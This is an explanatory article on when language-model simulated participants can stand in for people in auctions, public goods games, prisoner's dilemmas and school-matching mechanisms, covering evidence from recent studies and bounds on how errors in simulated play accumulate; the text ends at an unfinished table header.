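# When simulated participants can stand in for people in a game or mechanism

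## Games, mechanisms and simulated participants

A simulated participant is a computer program that takes a person's place in a game, an auction, a vote or a market. Economists have used such programs in laboratory experiments since the 1960s, and for most of that time the programs followed simple fixed rules. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of any text they receive. For example, a researcher describes an auction to the model, states what the item is worth to the bidder, asks for a bid, and treats the answer as a person's. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the researcher wants to learn from the auction.

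### Vocabulary

Osborne (2006), in *Strategic and extensive games*, defines a game by its players, the actions open to each player, and each player's preferences over combinations of everyone's actions. These preferences separate a game from a set of private decisions, because how well each player does depends on what the others do.

A mechanism is a game seen from the designer's side. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives economist Leonid Hurwicz's definition, in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and what everyone pays. In an election, the messages are ballots, and the outcome is a winner. The designer chooses the rule but not the messages, so needs some idea of how people will behave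 under it.

A policy is a full description of one participant's behaviour. It gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ for every $h$, where $h$ is what the participant has seen so far. For example, "contributes whatever the group averaged last round" is a policy once it also covers the first round, but "contributes 60 tokens on average" is not, because it leaves open what the participant does after everyone else has contributed nothing. A language model with a fixed prompt also plays a policy, even though nobody has written it down.

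An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do, but people in decades of experiments have departed from them in fairly regular ways. A program that plays the equilibrium can therefore be a poor stand-in for a person.

In full replacement, every participant is a program. In partial replacement, only some are, so the human participants may respond both to what the programs do and to knowing that some participants are programs.

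### Three games

**The public goods game.** Four players each receive 100 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and shares it equally among all four, whatever each put in. A player who contributes $c_i$ ends the round with

$$100 - c_i + \frac{1.5}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

Suppose the contributions are 100, 60, 40 and 0. The pot holds 200 tokens and grows to 300, and each player gets 75 back. The four end with 75, 115, 135 and 175 tokens, in that order, so the player who gave nothing does best. Each contributed token earns the group 1.5 tokens but returns only 0.375 to the contributor. In a single round, players who care only about their own earnings contribute nothing and keep their 100 tokens, although each would end with 150 if everyone contributed everything.

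These rules come from *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), in which groups played ten rounds and players saw only the group's total and their own earnings. Each group had three people and one simple program, so the experiment is a case of partial replacement. People do contribute, and in this experiment they gave more when the group had given more in the previous round, which is called conditional cooperation. Their contributions declined gradually over the session.

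In a **second-price auction**, every bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth £150 to Ana, £100 to Ben and £80 to Cleo, and each bids exactly that, Ana wins, pays £100 and is £50 better off.

Bidding one's true value is the best policy here whatever the others do, because Ana's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids more than £150, this changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between £150 and her bid, and then she wins at a loss. If she bids less, it changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between her bid and £150, and then she misses a purchase she would have gained from. People still often overbid. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that in one well-known experiment, about half the bids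 followed the best policy and about 40% were too high. If Ben overbids at £120, Ana still wins but the seller collects £20 more.

The same auction can run as an ascending clock, in which the price rises in steps, bidders drop out, and the last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. The incentives barely change, but people bid much closer to their true values.

**The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Osborne's payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

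| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, though both players prefer mutual cooperation. When the game is repeated, a player's policy can depend on earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over three rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and one who always cooperates gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

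In a networked version, many players occupy positions on a grid or other network, and each makes one choice per round that applies to all their neighbours. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment of this kind as its human benchmark. For each cooperating neighbour, a player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from defecting neighbours. With four neighbours, two of them cooperating, a player earns 14 points by cooperating and 20 by defecting.

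### From programmed opponents to language models

Experimenters first replaced people to get more control. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviews 90 economics experiments with computer players, spread over five decades. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against programmed opponents, so that differences between opponents would not affect the comparison. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) describes market experiments of the 1980s in which robots replaced human buyers because the humans had started to play strategically, which the theory under test ruled out. The robots were useful because, unlike those buyers, they bought at any price below their valuation. Duffy credits Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder with the first full replacement, in 1993, when they used programs that bid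 at random as both buyers and sellers. In a later tournament the goal was imitation, and programs that emulated human players competed against programs that tried to detect them.

With language models, imitating people became the usual aim. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed the Turing Experiment, in which a machine has to reproduce a representative sample of the participants in a study, rather than pass for one individual as in Alan Turing's original test. The largest OpenAI model they tried reproduced the known pattern in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But when the task was to estimate obscure quantities, most participants simulated with the newest models, including GPT-4, gave the exact melting point of aluminium, which a sample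 of people would not do. In the same year, John Horton circulated a draft built on GPT-3, which Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, have since redone with newer models. They give a language model preferences and information, put it in a situation and see what it does, as economists do with the perfectly rational *Homo economicus*.

The most obvious reason to simulate participants is to save money. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400, with over 5,000 bidders simulated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Mutzner and colleagues paid people an average of £8.95 an hour for a session of about 17 minutes, or roughly £2.50 each. At that rate, 5,000 people would cost more than £12,000. Simulations are also fast, and Horton and colleagues ran theirs in minutes.

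People also go missing. A group game needs everyone present at once, and in the public goods experiment one person leaving ended the session for the rest of the group: 310 people began and 246 finished. Some groups are hard to recruit at all, and Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note proposals to simulate elites and small minorities for that reason. (These are also the groups for which a researcher has the least human data to check the simulation against.)

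Simulated participants are also useful when there are too many designs to test on people. Four auction formats, five reserve prices and three closing rules make 60 combinations, and few laboratories could test them all. Some markets are also too big for a laboratory. March describes a 2018 study of matching markets in which Chen and colleagues first checked that people behaved no differently against 39 other people than against 39 programs drawing on those people's recorded choices. They then placed each person in a market with 3,999 such programs. Most studies with language models don't include a similar check for the exact game in question, and Horton and colleagues, who advocate the method, still hold that its results need confirmation with people.

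### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The simulation behaves like people" can mean a number of things. Hullman and colleagues found that studies variously check the direction of an effect, its size, the accuracy of single answers, whether human judges can spot the machine, and agreement with economic theory (which, given how people bid, is an odd test of likeness to people). For mechanisms, four claims matter:

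1. The simulated participant acts like a particular person. Given what Ana has seen, it does what Ana would do.
2. Its actions are spread like those of a population, with the right share of high, low and middling bids. This is distributional fit.
3. The group's outcomes are the same, to within a margin fixed in advance. This is outcome equivalence.
4. It ranks mechanisms as people would. If people do better under one format than another, so do the simulated participants.

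The auction with Ana, Ben and Cleo is enough to distinguish the first three. The table shows their real bids and three sets of simulated bids, in pounds.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 100 | 80 | Ana | 100 |
| Shuffled | 80 | 150 | 100 | Ben | 100 |
| Bunched | 101 | 100 | 99 | Ana | 100 |
| One miss | 150 | 145 | 80 | Ana | 145 |

The shuffled simulation reproduces the spread of bids exactly but gives every person the wrong bid. The seller's revenue is also right, but the item goes to Ben, who gains nothing from it, so the result is adequate for someone who cares about revenue but not for someone who cares about who gets the item. The bunched bids have almost no spread but still produce the right winner and the right price. In the last row, two of the three people are copied perfectly, but the price is £45 too high because the one wrong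 bid sets it.

If every simulated participant played exactly the policy of the person it replaced, after every possible history, the spread, the outcomes and the rankings would also match. Language models are far from this. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, gave models detailed descriptions of real people and measured how well the models predicted each person's departure from the average answer to survey questions. Across four datasets, the squared correlation between predicted and actual departures ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. In one of the four, which covers 18 studies, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best with 4.4%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both later models from 2025, scored lower. People are not fully consistent, which limits how well any model could predict their answers, but in another of the four datasets the same participants' repeated answers put that ceiling at about 61%.

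In the same study, the model's spread improved while its match to individuals got worse. Extra training on human answers widened the spread from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but the model then captured less than half as much as before of what was specific to a person's answer on a given question. These were survey answers, and the numbers may well differ for bids in games. A good match in spread is no evidence of a good match to individuals, and most studies do not test even the spread. Of 52 studies that Ahn and colleagues classified, 35 compared only averages, 11 compared spreads and 6 followed individuals across several questions.

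Simulated groups can reproduce the human outcome without reproducing how much individuals differ, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found in the networked prisoner's dilemma. Groups simulated with Llama 4, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025, showed the human pattern of cooperation that falls early and then levels off. But the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates on the grid was 0.07, against 0.17 among people. The agreement on outcomes should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers had picked Llama 4 from nine models for having the cooperation level closest to the human one. Even so, it averaged 29% on the grid, where people averaged 37%, and nobody had set a margin for deciding whether a gap of eight points counts as "the same".

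Ranking mechanisms is an easier task for a simulation, and the evidence here is more encouraging. Shah and colleagues compared five models with human results reconstructed from published experiments. No model reliably matched the size of people's errors, and most of those that erred in second-price auctions bid too low, whereas people bid too high. But like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all deviated more from theory in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bid, than in second-price auctions. GPT-4o's ranking of five formats had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which means the two agreed on eight of the ten pairs. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid so close to equilibrium that there were almost no errors to rank. None of the five models dates from 2026, and this agreement could fade if stronger models keep moving towards equilibrium play.

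The ranking also measures only how far bidders stray from theory, while a seller usually wants to know which format brings in more money. If simulated bidders bid too low where people bid too high, they could reverse the revenue ranking and still get the ranking by distance from theory right.

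## Deciding which outcomes must be preserved

No simulation matches people in every respect, so anyone who runs one has to decide which results must match, and that depends on how the results will be used. The shuffled bids in the previous section would be good enough for a seller planning a budget, but not for a government that wants a radio licence to go to the firm that values it most.

The same point applies to sales conversations. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares customers played by language models with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations, using records of who bought. Earlier studies had found that simulated customers talk realistically, but in this comparison they decided differently. After a sales pitch, they deliberated 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Simulated customers may be good enough for checking that a sales program answers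 questions sensibly, but a program trained on them would be learning from customers who are too reluctant to leave.

### From the strictest demand to the weakest

For mechanisms, the possible demands run roughly from the whole distribution of outcomes down to a bare ranking:

| What must match | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| The whole distribution of outcomes | A seller who must raise at least £80 and wants to know how often the auction will fall short |
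| The average outcome | A council that puts its expected income from many auctions into a budget |
| The direction of people's departure from theory | A platform deciding whether to warn bidders against bidding too high or too low |
| The ranking of mechanisms | A designer choosing between two formats |

Suppose an auction with people ends at £60 half the time and £140 the other half, while the same auction with simulated bidders always ends at £100. The average price is the same, but a seller who needs at least £80 would fall short in half of the real auctions and none of the simulated ones.

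A simulation that gets every average bid and price right also gets the direction of departure and the ranking by averages right. But a simulation can get either the direction or the ranking right without the other. Simulated bidders could overbid in every format, as people often do, and still do worst in the format that people find easiest. They could also underbid in every format and still produce the right ranking of formats.

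### Seven auction settings, five models

The most detailed evidence on these demands comes from the September 2026 version of Shah and colleagues' auction study. They looked at how far bidders departed from theory, in which direction, and how auction formats ranked by the size of those departures.

The seven settings differ in the auction format and in what bidders know. Two are sealed auctions, one first-price and one second-price, in which bidders' values are independent. Three use affiliated values, which share a common part, so a bidder with a high value should expect rivals to have high values too. One of these three is a sealed second-price auction, and the other two are clock auctions, one in which bidders learn when others drop out and one in which they don't. The last two settings are sealed first-price and second-price auctions for an item that is worth the same to everyone, though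 each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of its worth. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

The models were GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), the reasoning model GPT-5-mini (August 2025), and Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Three copies of the same model bid against each other. Each received the rules, its value or estimate, and an instruction to maximise expected profit. The models had no assigned personalities and were not trained on human bids.

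Published experiments seldom include individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids from summary statistics. They treated each bid as the theoretical bid multiplied by a ratio, which was close to 1 for some people, above 1 for others and below 1 for the rest. For economist Shengwu Li's second-price experiment, mentioned earlier, they put half the bids close to the theoretical bid, 40% of them above it and 10% of them below. They then chose the size of the overbids so that the average bid was 1.08 times value, as in Li's data. That puts the average overbid about 22% above value.

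To compare formats they used the scaled mean absolute deviation,

$$\Delta_m = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|b - b^*_m|}{\mathbb{E}\,[b^*_m]},$$

where $b$ is a bid and $b^*_m$ is the bid that theory prescribes in setting $m$, given what the bidder knows. In second-price and clock auctions with private values, $b^*_m$ is the bidder's value. In a first-price auction with $n$ bidders and independent values spread evenly upwards from zero, it is $(n-1)/n$ of the value. With three bidders, then, people with values of 30 and 15 should bid 20 and 10. If they bid 24 and 9, their errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5 against an average prescribed bid of 15, so $\Delta$ is about 17%. Overbids and underbids count alike.

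The table gives this deviation in percent. A dash marks cells with eight or fewer usable bids.

| Setting | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
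| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock, exits visible | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The sizes mostly do not match. For the five settings without a common value, Shah and colleagues worked out a range of plausible human figures, and no model fell inside it more than twice. GPT-4o did so once, in the sealed second-price auction with affiliated values, but 92% of its erroneous bids there were too low, whereas 80% of people's were too high. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's errors were overbids, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were underbids. Only Claude's errors were mostly overbids, at about two thirds. The match was better in first-price auctions, where people and the three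 larger non-reasoning models all tended to bid above equilibrium.

The ranking holds up much better for those three models. GPT-4o's rank correlation is 0.60, or (8 − 2)/10, because eight pairs agree and two disagree. Both disagreements involve the clock with hidden exits, and in one of them the human results differ only slightly, at 5.8% and 5.6%. When Shah and colleagues resampled the bids and redrew the human benchmarks 2,000 times, the correlation was positive every time, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.00. Claude and Gemini each scored 0.67 on the four settings where they had enough bids.

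GPT-5-mini and Llama-3-8B failed for opposite reasons. GPT-5-mini's correlation of −0.33 reflects only the order of tiny errors of 0.1%, 0.2% and 1.4%. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of going through the price steps, so it left no bids. Llama-3-8B made errors of more than 38% in every setting without a common value, and it ranked the three sealed formats in the reverse of the human order. Even so, all five models deviated more in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do.

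Two further tests covered changes a designer might make. People bid closer to their values when the experimenter describes a sealed second-price auction as an automatic clock. The same wording cut GPT-4o's deviation from value from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini had little error left to remove, which could explain a lack of improvement but not why the error nearly doubled. In an eBay-style auction, the decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, and in 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Field data from eBay and early Amazon also show more late bidding when the end is fixed.

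### Why the ranking may match, and how far to trust it

GPT-4o and people partly agree on which auctions are harder because GPT-4o barely responds to the payment rule. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that it bids 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price and third-price ones. A bidder who always bids 85% of value would be 15% too low in a second-price auction, but 27.5% too high in a first-price auction with three bidders, where equilibrium is two thirds of value. First-price auctions therefore appear harder, as they do for people, even though the bidder behaves the same way in both. This doesn't explain GPT-4o's much smaller errors in clock auctions, which look like a real response to the format.

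The rebuilt benchmarks also have limits. The bands around the human figures measure only the uncertainty left by the published statistics, not how much another group of people might differ. The shape of the underbids is an assumption, and for one source no version of the model could match both the reported frequencies and the reported regression. The human figures also come from different laboratories, which used different numbers of bidders and ranges of values, so a difference between two formats may be partly due to how the experiments were run.

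The first-price figure depends heavily on the number of bidders. According to Shah and colleagues, people in those experiments bid close to their full value. There were five bidders, so equilibrium was 80% of value and a full-value bid was 25% too high, which is almost exactly the 24.8% in the table. With three bidders, as in the simulations, the same behaviour would score 50%. The apparent match with the three larger non-reasoning models, which scored 24% to 28%, is therefore largely a coincidence. The ranking would not change, since first-price would still be the hardest of the private-value formats. Shah and colleagues use the benchmarks only for orderings and directions.

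Newer models may be worse stand-ins for people in auctions because they bid closer to what theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues also tested a more capable group, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that these models already bid close to truthfully. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, play 38 games, and likewise reports play close to theory in second-price auctions. The models did not converge on cooperation. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with roughly 37% for people in one-shot games. The rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A ranking that holds for one model could easily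 fail for its successor.

### Matching students to schools: a ranking that reverses

Matching mechanisms assign people to places without using prices. In deferred acceptance, each student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This continues until no school rejects anyone. A student can never gain by misreporting her preferences.

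Deferred acceptance can leave students in places they would like to swap. This happens when a student holds a place at a school for a while, pushing another student out, and then loses it. The efficiency-adjusted version finds such cases, removes the school from the first student's list and runs the procedure again. Students get better places overall, but some can now gain by misreporting their preferences.

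Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran these mechanisms with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025). Five applicants competed for five places, everyone knew everyone's preferences, and each combination of conditions ran 100 times. For these two mechanisms they reused the instructions from a human experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten, so the model and human results can be compared more directly than usual. The table shows how often applicants reported their true preferences.

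| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | about 70% | 87% |

The models were more truthful under deferred acceptance, but people were more truthful under the adjusted version, so the simulation fails even the weakest requirement. If a designer who wanted honest reports trusted the simulation, they would choose deferred acceptance, and people would report truthfully about 55% of the time instead of 70%.

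The contrast with the auctions makes some sense. In the auctions, the formats where people stray furthest from the best bid are mostly those where that bid is harder to work out, and a model that makes mistakes can make them in the same formats. In the matching experiment, people were more honest under the mechanism that gives them less reason to be, so a model that follows the incentives gets the order of the mechanisms wrong. The models also differed from each other. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants trade their priorities at schools, GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful than under the adjusted version, and Gemini was generally less truthful.

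Hoshino and colleagues were studying programs that act on people's behalf and did not set out to imitate anyone. A prompt asking for human-like behaviour might have produced a closer match to people, but someone would have to check that against real participants.

### What a wrong choice costs

Rank correlation treats every swapped pair of mechanisms alike, though a designer will use only one mechanism. A more useful measure is the designer's loss: human welfare under the best mechanism, minus human welfare under the mechanism that the simulation picks. Welfare here means the participants' total benefit, though revenue or any other goal can take its place. If $W(m)$ is human welfare under mechanism $m$, $m^*$ is the mechanism with the highest human welfare and $\hat m$ the one with the highest simulated welfare, then

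$$L = W(m^*) - W(\hat m).$$

Take three mechanisms and two simulations:

| | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 | Mechanism 3 | Picks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 66 | 60 | | |
| Simulation A | 85 | 88 | 62 | Mechanism 2 | 4 |
| Simulation B | 40 | 35 | 20 | Mechanism 1 | 0 |

A designer who relies on Simulation A chooses Mechanism 2, where people get 66 instead of the 70 they could have had under Mechanism 1. A designer who relies on Simulation B chooses Mechanism 1, although B is further from the human figure for every mechanism. B misses by about 34 points on average, compared with 13 for A, but its errors are all in the same direction and largely cancel when the designer compares mechanisms.

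More exactly, let $e_m$ be simulated welfare minus human welfare. The simulation picks $\hat m$ only if $\hat m$ scores at least as well as $m^*$ in the simulation, so the errors must have made up the whole human gap between the two. It follows that

$$L \le e_{\hat m} - e_{m^*}.$$

For Simulation A the right-hand side is 22 − 15 = 7, and the actual loss is 4. If no welfare figure is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the loss cannot exceed $2\varepsilon$.

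*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) measures the same quantity in the design of genetic circuits, where one simulator is used to pick a design and another, which takes more computation, is used to score it. On a scale where 0 is the best possible pick and 1 the worst, the first simulator's average loss across 72 cases was 0.37. For one set of yeast components, changing only the goal, from a clear signal to a low burden on the cell's growth, raised the loss from 0.11 to 0.80. If auctions are anything like this, a simulation that works well for picking by revenue needs a separate check before anyone uses it to pick for welfare.

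A designer can't calculate the loss without knowing human welfare under every candidate mechanism, including those people have never tried, but can test the simulation's top-ranked mechanisms in a human experiment. In Flynn's tests, spending about a third of the budget on re-scoring the top designs with the expensive simulator cut the average excess loss from 0.305 to 0.016. Flynn chose that fraction on the same data, so the result probably overstates the improvement. Shah and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for auctions, and estimate that a comparable human study would cost about $15,000, against less than $400 for their GPT-4o experiments. This approach can't find the best mechanism if the simulation drops it in the first round.

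### Setting a margin in advance

Before seeing any results, the designer should choose how far simulated outcomes can differ from human ones and still count as a match. In the networked prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, simulated players cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. Someone who already knew this could report a match by choosing a margin of ten percentage points, or a failure by choosing five.

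The margin should depend on the decision. If a designer is willing to lose up to 2 points of welfare, then by the inequality above it is enough for every simulated welfare figure to be within 1 point of the human one. This condition is stricter than necessary, since Simulation B's figures are off by 30 points or more and still lead to the correct choice. For a choice between mechanisms, it is better to apply the margin to the difference in welfare between them. People gain 4 points from having Mechanism 1 rather than Mechanism 2. This gain is 5 in Simulation B and −3 in Simulation A, so with a margin of 2 on the difference, B passes and A fails. Only errors that favour a worse mechanism need a limit, so it is harmless that both simulations exaggerate Mechanism 1's lead over Mechanism 3.

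Zhu and colleagues committed to margins in a study that compared prompts with each other, not models with people. They set margins of $0.50 and $1.00 on the average bidding error, in auctions where values averaged about $24.50. Prompting models to consider the worst case lowered the average error from $3.24 to $3.07, and a test against the larger margin let them conclude that any change was smaller than $1.00. The usual finding of "no significant difference" would not have shown that, because a small or noisy sample can also produce it.

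It also helps to know how much human groups differ. Hoshino and colleagues cite a review in which rates of truth-telling under deferred acceptance ranged from 30% to 70% across human experiments, so a second group of people might fall outside a five-point margin around a single experiment's result. But this range doesn't justify a forty-point margin, which would allow almost any choice of mechanism. If the decision needs a narrower margin than repeated human experiments could meet, the designer needs more human data before using the simulation to decide.

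### When a ranking is not enough

A correct ranking of formats doesn't help with decisions that depend on levels, such as where to set the reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item. Suppose a second-price auction attracts only one bidder, who will pay the reserve price if it is £100 or less and otherwise leave. If the simulated bidder would pay only £85, the seller sets the reserve at £85 and loses £15. If the simulated bidder would pay £110, the seller sets it at £110, sells nothing and loses £100. The second error is smaller but loses the seller far more money, so the direction of the error matters here as much as its size. With more bidders, the seller also needs to know how often the highest bid will fall just above or just below the reserve, so the simulation needs to match the distribution of bids well.

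Revenue forecasts have the same problem. With three bidders whose values are spread evenly between £0 and £48, the highest value averages £36 and the second-highest £24. In equilibrium, both first-price and second-price auctions bring in £24 on average. Simulated bidders who always bid 85% of their value would bring in £30.60 in the first-price auction and £20.40 in the second-price one. They rank the two formats by difficulty just as people do, but a forecast based on their bids would have the first-price auction earning 50% more. If real bidders in the second-price auction bid 8% above value, the average in Li's experiment, the seller would collect about £25.90, which is £5.50 more than the simulation predicted.

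## Working out how closely simulated play must match human play

A designer who has set a margin of error for revenue or welfare still needs to know how accurate each simulated decision must be to stay within it. This depends on how long the game lasts, how participants react to one another, and how the mechanism turns their actions into an outcome.

### When the match is exact

Suppose $n$ people play $T$ rounds. Let $h_{it}$ be everything person $i$ has seen before choosing in round $t$, including their own earlier choices, and let $a_{it}$ be the choice. If people influence each other only through what they see in the game, the probability of a complete record of play $x$ is the product of the probabilities of all the choices in it:

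$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_{it}\mid h_{it}).$$

If the mechanism breaks ties at random, this adds a factor that doesn't depend on who is playing. If copies with the same $\pi_i$ replace the people, every factor stays the same, so every record is as likely as before. The mechanism computes prices, winners and payments from the record, so their distributions stay the same too.

The copies only have to match people after histories that can arise when people play, because all other histories have probability zero whether people or copies are playing. They also don't have to reason as people do, since only their behavior matters. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) relies on the same fact to let a program that plans around another agent merge all its models of that agent that behave identically, without making its decisions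 worse. A weaker relation, action equivalence, groups models that choose the same action at one particular time step, which is not enough for a game with several rounds.

The copies also have to be drawn in the same way as the people. Suppose that in half of all villages everyone always contributes to the common pot, in the other half nobody does, and each group of four comes from a single village. Then all four contribute in half of the groups. If a researcher draws four copies independently from the whole population, all four contribute in only 1/16 of the groups. To match the human result, the researcher has to draw a village first and then four copies from that village.

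### How small errors add up

Total variation distance measures how far the copy's probabilities for a single decision are from people's. If people contribute with probability 0.60 and the copy with probability 0.62, the distance is 0.02. With more than two options, it is the largest difference between their probabilities of choosing from any one set of options, such as "at least 50 tokens".

We can see how these errors add up by imagining a human group and a partly or fully copied group playing side by side, with one random number between 0 and 1 drawn for each decision and used in both groups. The person contributes if the number is below 0.60 and the copy if it is below 0.62, so they act differently only when it falls in between, which happens 2% of the time. Any two distributions can be paired this way so that the chance of a difference equals their total variation distance.

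As long as nothing has differed, both groups have the same history, so the next decision again differs with probability at most $e$. With $k$ replaced players and $T$ rounds, copies make $kT$ decisions, and the chance that any of them differs is at most $kTe$. If none differs, both groups end with the same outcome. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{outcome with people},\ \text{outcome with copies}) \le kTe.$$

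With $e = 0.02$ and ten rounds, the bound is 0.8 when copies replace all four players and 0.2 when a copy replaces one. Multiplying the chances of agreement instead of adding the chances of a difference gives the tighter bound $1-(1-e)^{kT}$, which is 0.55 for four players and 0.18 for one.

The error can exceed $e$ after some histories, as long as it averages $e$ over the histories that people reach. This is enough because the first difference always occurs at a history that the human group has also reached. In principle, a researcher can therefore estimate $e$ from records of human play alone.

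A designer can also use the bound to work out how small $e$ must be. If an outcome can vary over a range of $R$, its average can shift by at most $R \times kTe$. In the public goods game, the average contribution lies between 0 and 100 tokens. For the bound to guarantee a shift of no more than 5 tokens over ten rounds, $e$ must be at most 0.00125 with four copies, or 0.005 with one. Few experiments could establish that $e$ is this small, because estimating just one probability near one half with a standard error of 0.00125 takes about 160,000 observations.

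Most simulations do better than the bound, because the bound covers the worst case, in which all errors push the outcome the same way and a single wrong action can change it completely. In a second-price auction with many bidders, a small mistake by the lowest bidder does not change the winner or the price. The bound is useless for very large groups because it exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance. With 4,000 copies and one round, for example, $kTe$ is 80.

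How far the real effect falls short of the bound depends mostly on how participants react to each other's slips. Suppose four people contribute all 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and their simulated copies do the same except that each contributes nothing one time in fifty. If the copies ignore each other's slips, the average contribution falls from 100 tokens to 98. If instead both the people and the copies stop contributing for good once anyone fails to contribute, the people never stop, but the copies' average falls to about 70 because one slip ends all later contributions. The copies' error rate, measured on human play, is 0.02 in both cases. The chance of ten rounds without a missing contribution also falls from 100% to 45% in both cases, so the sharper bound of 0.55 is exact for that event.

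In partial replacement, the bound also assumes that the other people's policies are fixed. These people can still respond to what the copy does, because a policy covers every history, but they must respond as they would to a person who did the same. If they behave differently because they know or suspect that a program is playing, the bound no longer applies.

### Persistent types and Kuhn's theorem

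Suppose half of all people contribute in every round and half never do. A researcher sees that 50% of people contribute in each round, and builds copies that each flip a coin every round to decide whether to contribute. In a single round, nobody could tell groups of four people from groups of four copies, because all four members contribute in 1/16 of groups in both cases, and smaller numbers of contributors are equally common too. Over ten rounds, the chance that all four members always contribute is still 1/16 for people, but $(1/2)^{40}$, or about 9 in 10 trillion, for copies.

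The average does not reveal this problem, because both kinds of group make 20 of the 40 possible contributions on average. The standard deviation of the group total, however, is 10 for people and about 3 for copies. The error per decision also shows the problem if the researcher calculates it after each history. The error is zero in the first round. From the second round on it is 0.5, because a person who has contributed is certain to do so again, while a copy does so half the time.

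The people in this example follow a mixed strategy, in which chance picks a complete plan at the start and the player sticks to it. The copy follows a behavioural strategy, which sets the probability of each action separately at every decision. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that any mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy with the same results, provided players remember everything they have seen and done. Here the equivalent strategy is to flip a coin in the first round and then repeat one's own choice. The probability that all four members of a group contribute in every round is then 1/16, as it is with people.

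In this case, remembering the last round is enough, but usually it isn't. Suppose instead that half of people contribute 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A person's earlier choices are then evidence of which type they are:

| The person's own choices so far | Chance of contributing next |
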